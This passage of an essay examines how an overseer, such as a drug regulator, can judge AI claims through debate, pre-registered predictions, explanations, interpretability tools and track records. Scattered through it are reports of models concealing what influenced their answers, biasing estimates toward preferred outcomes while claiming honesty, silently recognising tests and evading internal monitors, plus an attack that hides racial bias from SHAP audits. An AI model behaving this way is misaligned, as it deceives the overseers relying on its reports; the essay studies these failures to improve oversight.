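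*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to AI judges, at least when developers use the judges' decisions as a training signal. It doesn't test whether such training would produce an honest system, which would also depend on how the training turns out and on whether obfuscated arguments remain a problem. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined human judges in debates with known correct answers, where one side was deliberately given rhetorical strategies. It concludes that human biases compromise the method, whereas the proofs assume that the human judge is reliable. For now, a debate win before a human judge is evidence with an error rate that somebody has to measure, like the result of any plausibility check.

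### What an empirical check can borrow

Overseers can still use some of the features that make a check sound. The most powerful is making random choices after the claim is fixed. A randomized trial does this when it assigns patients to treatments at random. The statistician Ronald Fisher showed in the 1920s and 1930s why random assignment works.

Suppose the drug has no effect on anyone's kidneys. The same patients would then develop kidney disease no matter how the coin lands, so the coin only determines which group each patient is counted in. If the investigators commit beforehand to accepting the claim only when the result is among the most extreme 5% of possible assignments, a false claim has at most a 5% chance of passing. Differences in blood pressure, income or anything nobody has thought of can't raise that limit. Requiring the claim to pass two separate trials would lower it to 1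 in 400. The guarantee requires people independent of the system to assign the drugs and count the cases, and it weakens if many patients drop out.

When a trial would take too long, the regulator can have the system register a prediction before next year's records exist. The system would have to state which patients it will compare, what counts as kidney disease, and how large a risk ratio it expects, so that it can't adjust any of these to fit the results. The register must include every prediction, because otherwise the system could make 100 and draw attention only to the successes.

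Requiring researchers to register a trial's main outcome in advance may have made medical trials much less likely to report a benefit. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when registration was required, only 2 did. Ordinary care also improved over the period, leaving less for a new treatment to add, so registration may not account for the whole drop.

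The regulator can get a quicker answer by testing claims against existing records withheld from the system, perhaps from another region. These records become less reliable as a test with repeated use, because a system that receives the result each time can keep submitting claims until one passes. The regulator also needs to be sure that the system wasn't trained on the records, which is harder with existing records than with those of future patients.

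New records and registered predictions don't remove confounding. If high blood pressure produced the original association, it will produce it again next year, so the system's prediction will come true even if the drug is harmless.

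## Do explanations or track records serve an overseer better?

If high blood pressure produced the kidney association, next year's records would repeat the error, but an accurate explanation could expose it immediately. The regulator's staff could then redo the analysis with a better comparison group. An explanation can show which step to fix, while a failed plausibility check usually shows only that something is wrong.

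The regulator gets this benefit only if the explanation matches what the system did and staff notice the faulty step when they read it. Researchers have tested both conditions, with mostly discouraging results.

### Scores for each input

One common kind of explanation gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. SHAP, a widely used method, estimates this by comparing the system's output with and without the input. Most systems can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a reference sample of other cases. Whoever chooses the sample can influence the score.

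Suppose a lender's model subtracts 20 points from every applicant of a particular race and adds up the other inputs. If 20% of the reference sample is of that race, replacing such an applicant's race with one drawn from the sample removes the penalty 80% of the time, so SHAP scores the applicant's race at −16 points. If the lender supplies a sample in which 92% are of that race, the score is only −1.6, although every applicant of that race still loses 20 points.

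An auditor would probably notice such a lopsided sample. But *AI Epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) describes an attack by Laberge and colleagues that cut the apparent importance of race by 90% without making the model discriminate any less. An auditor can block this kind of attack by drawing the reference sample independently. Even then, the regulator could not tell from a high score for "takes the drug" whether the system had made a fair comparison.

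### What models write about their own reasoning

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers usually test this reasoning by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

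In tests published in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models that anyone can download and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. By a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time, so an overseer who sees only the answer misses most of the admissions. The rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

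Suppose the regulator's system mentions fatal flaws in its analysis as often as these models mentioned hints, the staff recognise every flaw it mentions, and true claims never appear flawed. An explanation with no apparent flaw would then raise the chance that a claim is true from 10% to about 16% if the system mentions 40% of its flaws, or to about 53% if it mentions 90%. Both figures are probably optimistic, because if blood pressure never entered the system's analysis, its reasoning may contain no sign of the omission.

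Recent models often ignore hints, which makes the test less useful. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for biases that come from a model's own preferences. Models were asked for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad cause if it didn't, or the reverse. The threshold was the model's median answer without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates should have favored the good cause half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6.

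Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen models often admitted that they were aiming for the good cause, while the Claude models mostly claimed to be ignoring the bet. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. According to a summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48, then 41 and finally 36 million, while claiming to be honest. A reader who believed this claim would have been misled, though the drift might have been noticeable from the numbers. The results aren't a fair ranking of companies, because Betley and colleagues developed most of the tests on Claude models.

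They found a similar bias when a user asked a more realistic question, how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was considering other companies. The models' answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. A system inclined to protect patients could inflate an estimate of a drug's risk in the same way.

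Reasoning can help an overseer even when it doesn't match what produced the answer, as the drifting giraffe estimates show. It can also accurately reflect what produced the answer without helping the overseer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that researchers need to test for accuracy and usefulness separately. In one of its tests, a panel of language models read the reasoning along with the answer and did no better than if it had always guessed the most common category.

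The best evidence for explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models answer questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted how the first model would answer a similar question, with and without seeing the explanation. The researchers measured how much the explanation helped by

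gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the accuracy of predictions from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25%, because it removes a quarter of the errors. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when the other models were stronger, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

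But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave a principle of not intervening as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

Being able to predict a system's next answer also doesn't show that the current answer or the next one is right. If the system consistently blames the drug for damage caused by high blood pressure, an accurate explanation of how it reached that answer helps only if someone recognises the error.

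### Doctors who saw the explanations

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether clinicians recognise errors of this kind. Clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps of the chest X-ray showing which areas had influenced the prediction.

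The researchers had deliberately biased some of the predictions. For example, one model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI and changed as follows:

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 |
| Standard AI with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 |

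The biased models' heat maps highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. Yet the heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points the clinicians had lost, a difference that chance could explain. The confidence interval allowed for a benefit of up to 7.2 points, so the heat maps may have helped somewhat, but even a benefit that large would have left more than a third of the loss.

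Heat maps are a crude form of explanation, and a regulator's staff would have more time than someone filling in a survey. But *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

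### Reading the model's internals

Training can shape a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. The numbers inside the model may be harder to fake, because developers seldom reward a model directly for them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates these numbers into ordinary sentences. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested but didn't say so.

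In controlled tests, tools for reading internals have helped much less. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make decisions by hidden rules. Some models learned to explain the true rule, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted others. When the model explained its true rule, asking for the explanation worked at least as well as any tool. When the explanation was missing or false, tools that measured how strongly each input affected the decision improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Most other tools did not reliably help.

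*Pando* and similar tests use behaviour that researchers have planted. In one of them, *AuditBench* (2026), tools for reading a model's internals did worse at uncovering the planted behaviour than the best methods of questioning the model. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied mistakes that arose on their own. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a simple random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

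A second model then predicted which edits would change the first model's behaviour. Three tools for reading internals, including natural language autoencoders, did not improve its predictions. Their output usually included both the feature that mattered and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other. A complete investigation by editing the prompt cost only one or two dollars. An overseer who can run the system may therefore learn more by changing its inputs, as with the shuffled patient records, than by reading its internals.

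Models also have some control over their internals. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can sometimes evade internal monitors when told to, though *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) found significant control in only three of the ten models it tested. Even a correct reading of a model's internals may not be enough. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study in which hazards were detected in a model's internals 53 percentage points more often than the model's output reflected them.

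### Accepting what works

In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London argued that doctors already accept accurate tools they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and lithium for bipolar disorder without agreement on how it worked. London thought confirming that an AI system is accurate at its intended task mattered more than explaining it. He also warned against relying on medical theories, which are often incomplete or wrong, and the CAST trial of heart drugs supports that warning.

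London's argument justifies accepting an opaque tool only once people have tested it, as they had with aspirin.

Durán and Formanek defend a related position called computational reliabilism. It adapts the idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, a researcher can justifiably believe the output of an opaque simulation without knowing its steps if there are good reasons to think the simulation is reliable, such as testing and a history of successes.

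The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen objects that science depends on trust between people who can answer for their results. If a researcher uses an opaque system to classify data, nobody can explain the individual classifications or guarantee that any value judgments behind them were acceptable. The system can't take responsibility for those choices and, in her view, neither can the researcher.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that human minds are opaque too. A radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to the relevant part of the scan and cite her training and past accuracy, but she can't guarantee that nothing else influenced her. If that ruled out trust, nobody could trust any scientist. Peters therefore suggests that the degree of trust should depend on how much uncertainty remains.

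This is a good reply to anyone who demands complete transparency. But a system may make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas different radiologists make partly different mistakes. Peters also thinks that reliability is not enough, and that developers must provide explanations that are sufficiently faithful to what the system did. Developers can test an explanation by hiding the inputs it highlights and checking whether the output changes. The evidence on stated reasoning suggests that many current explanations would not be faithful enough.

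### Comparing the two

In Bayes' theorem, a track record supplies the prior odds, which an explanation then updates. The regulator's assumption that one in ten of the system's claims was true had to come from a track record or a guess. If research has instead confirmed 35 of the system's 40 earlier claims, and the kidney claim is of the same kind, the regulator can start from a probability of 87.5%. But with only 40 claims, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%.

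Suppose the regulator also gets an explanation. If explanations expose the fault in 60% of false claims and never make a true claim look false, one that reveals no fault multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 2.5. That raises the 87.5% to about 95%, but it would raise 10% only to 22%. A regulator who could have only one of the two would usually do better with a good record, as long as it covered the kind of claim being judged. But an explanation that reveals a fatal error should outweigh even an excellent record.

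### Breast cancer and hurricanes

A Swedish trial of breast screening shows how to establish an AI system's track record without explaining the system. About 106,000 women took part. For half of them, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. For the other half, an AI system marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists then usually read the highest-risk mammograms, and one read the rest.

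*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening with AI found 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8%) for standard screening, with no more false alarms. The other cancers were found between screenings. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer.

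The detection rates may overstate the benefit. The two groups were almost the same size, so we would expect similar numbers of cancers, but 65 more were diagnosed in the AI group. Some of the extra tumours would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Finding harmless tumours raises the detection rate without helping anyone. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better measure of what screening missed. The AI group had 82 of these and the other group had 93, a 12% difference that could be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that the AI-supported procedure was at least no worse than two radiologists, and hospitals with similar patients and equipment can rely on that result without knowing how the system calculates its scores.

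Hurricane forecasts build a track record much faster, because they can be checked against the storm's path within five days. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and checks forecasts against storms' actual paths and strength every season. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September of the 2026 season, Google DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. AFP (2026), in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, adds that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

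Tests of whether such models respond to disturbances as physics predicts can add to this record, but forecasters don't need to wait for them. However, successive forecasts of one storm share many of the same errors, so hundreds of forecasts from a season with a dozen storms amount to far fewer independent tests. An average can also hide unusual cases, as it did with Pangu-Weather's forecasts of the typhoons that turned suddenly.

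### Where records run out

The regulator's 40 earlier claims could have a similar problem. Suppose 36 of them concerned reactions within a month of taking a drug, and 34 of those were right. The other four concerned diseases that take years to develop, and only one was right. The overall record would still be 35 out of 40, but the record relevant to kidney disease would be one out of four.

Track records face what philosophers call the generality problem for reliabilism. Any process belongs to many types, and its reliability depends on which type we choose. The choice matters a great deal with AI. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI made consultants faster and better at many tasks. But on one complex task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than those who did not. A new kind of claim may have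 no relevant track record.

When a system rarely makes claims, its track record builds too slowly. To show with 95% confidence that a system is wrong no more than 1% of the time, an overseer must check 299 claims and find no errors. For a system that makes ten such claims a year, that would take 30 years.

Some claims take years to resolve, while developers often replace models within months. By the time research has settled whether the drug causes kidney disease, the track record will describe a system that nobody uses any more. Acting on the claim may also prevent the regulator from checking it. If doctors stop prescribing the drug after a warning, the predicted cases won't appear, whether or not the claim was true.

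Even where track records are possible, people often don't keep them. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of documents on AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that only 9.0% of the documents contained a study planned to follow the device's performance after release. They argue that institutions should authorise AI the way they authorise surgeons. Surgeons don't have to explain how their brains work, but they do have to pass examinations, answer for mistakes and stop operating if they lose their licence.

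One proposal sets six requirements for AI: approval for one specific use, independent checks, monitoring, a named responsible party, a way to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing approval. A system that failed any one of these would not be approved, however good it was in other respects.

### AI epidemiology

Tempest-Walters proposes a way for institutions to build such records as they work. The proposal, first published in December 2025 and since revised, invokes Hill directly. Hill and Doll justified action against smoking before anyone knew the molecular mechanism, and Tempest-Walters wants institutions to find patterns in AI failures without first understanding the models. In the revised version, each time an expert consults an AI system, software records eight fields:

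| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Mission | The task the expert gave the AI |
| Conclusion | The AI's recommendation |
| Justification | The reasons it gave |
| Risk level | How much is at stake |
| Policy alignment | How well the recommendation fits the institution's rules and guidelines |
| Evidential alignment | How well it fits the established evidence |
| Override | Whether the expert did something else |
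| Corrective option | What the expert did instead |

In one example, an AI is asked to recommend tests for a 45-year-old heavy smoker with a persistent cough. It recommends urgent imaging because the symptoms could indicate cancer. A second language model compares the recommendation with guidelines and rates each kind of alignment high, medium or low. Experts see these ratings before they decide. Over thousands of cases, the institution could also learn which kinds of recommendation its experts tend to reject and what they prefer instead.

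Tempest-Walters plans to validate the method in three stages. The first would test whether judges give consistent ratings, with a target of 0.75 on the intraclass correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between raters. The second would test whether the ratings flag recommendations that human raters would also mark down. Only the third would test whether low ratings correlate with bad outcomes, such as harm to patients.

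The original version tried the method on three eye patients and reported an intraclass correlation coefficient of 0.89. That number is actually the share of the nine risk, alignment and accuracy ratings that one ophthalmologist agreed with (eight out of nine). An intraclass correlation compares the differences between cases with the disagreements between raters. It can't be calculated for the accuracy ratings because all three were "high", so the cases didn't differ. The ophthalmologist was also reviewing the software's ratings instead of scoring the cases independently, which makes agreement more likely.

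The revised version no longer has an accuracy rating and uses evidential alignment instead, a more modest name for what a judge can measure by comparing text with guidelines. It also includes a larger trial, on 19 written rheumatology cases from an earlier study. Each case came with treatment plans from a board of rheumatologists, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the judge rated all 57 plans against European guidelines. The ratings from the first run add up as follows:

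| Author of the plan | Policy alignment (high / medium / low) | Evidential alignment (high / medium / low) |
|---|---|---|
| Rheumatology board | 13 / 3 / 3 | 8 / 2 / 9 |
| GPT-4 | 9 / 4 / 6 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7 / 5 / 7 | 7 / 4 / 8 |

The policy ratings follow the order one might expect, with the specialists first and the oldest model last, but the evidential ratings do not. The judge gave the specialists' plans a low evidential rating in nine of the 19 cases, more often than it did for either AI model. The specialists may have departed from the evidence that often, or the judge may have marked them down for writing less about their reasons. No patient received these plans as part of the trial, so we can't use outcomes to tell which explanation is right.

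The risk levels are also puzzling. In the original version, they depended only on the stakes of the case, so all three plans for one patient should have had the same level, but the levels differed in four of the 19 cases.

### How far the comparison with Hill goes

Doll and Hill recorded how much doctors smoked and then which of them died. The alignment ratings are meant to correspond to the smoking records, but no outcomes corresponding to the deaths are measured until the third stage. The first two stages can show only that judges agree with each other and with people about how well a recommendation fits the guidelines and the evidence.

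This is a check for coherence, one of Hill's viewpoints, and it would likewise do poorly when the truth is surprising. A judge using the medical literature of 1847 would have rated Semmelweis's handwashing low, and one using the literature of the mid-1990s would have approved of hormones for preventing heart disease.

An expert's decision to override the AI isn't a good substitute for an outcome either. Experts may share the mistakes in the guidelines, and in the revised version they see the ratings before they decide. Tempest-Walters acknowledges this and does not use overrides to validate the ratings.

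Real outcomes would help, but they can also mislead. In a hypothetical example from the original version, mortgage advisers overrule 68% of an AI's rejections of applicants recovering from medical bankruptcy. The applicants they approve default less often than other borrowers (2.8% compared with 3.6%), so the software labels the AI's rejections unreliable. But the advisers presumably approved the most promising applicants. The remaining 32% never got a mortgage, so nobody knows how many would have defaulted, and the AI could have been right about all of them.

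The Framingham study, which Tempest-Walters also cites, may be a closer precedent than Hill. Doctors use its findings to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease from measurements such as blood pressure and cholesterol. A measurement can help predict a disease without causing it, so alignment ratings could help an institution decide which recommendations to review even if the ratings pass none of Hill's tests of causation.

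Whether alignment with the guidelines causes better recommendations or only predicts them would matter once developers began training their systems to get higher ratings. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), extra heartbeats predicted death, but drugs that suppressed them killed patients. Low alignment could likewise predict bad recommendations even if training an AI to sound more like the guidelines did not improve them.

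The kidney claim would be a hard case for the method. If no guideline or published study mentioned that the drug could damage the kidneys, the judge would probably rate the claim low on both kinds of alignment. The regulator would learn that the claim was new, but the purpose of running the system was to find side effects that nobody knew about.
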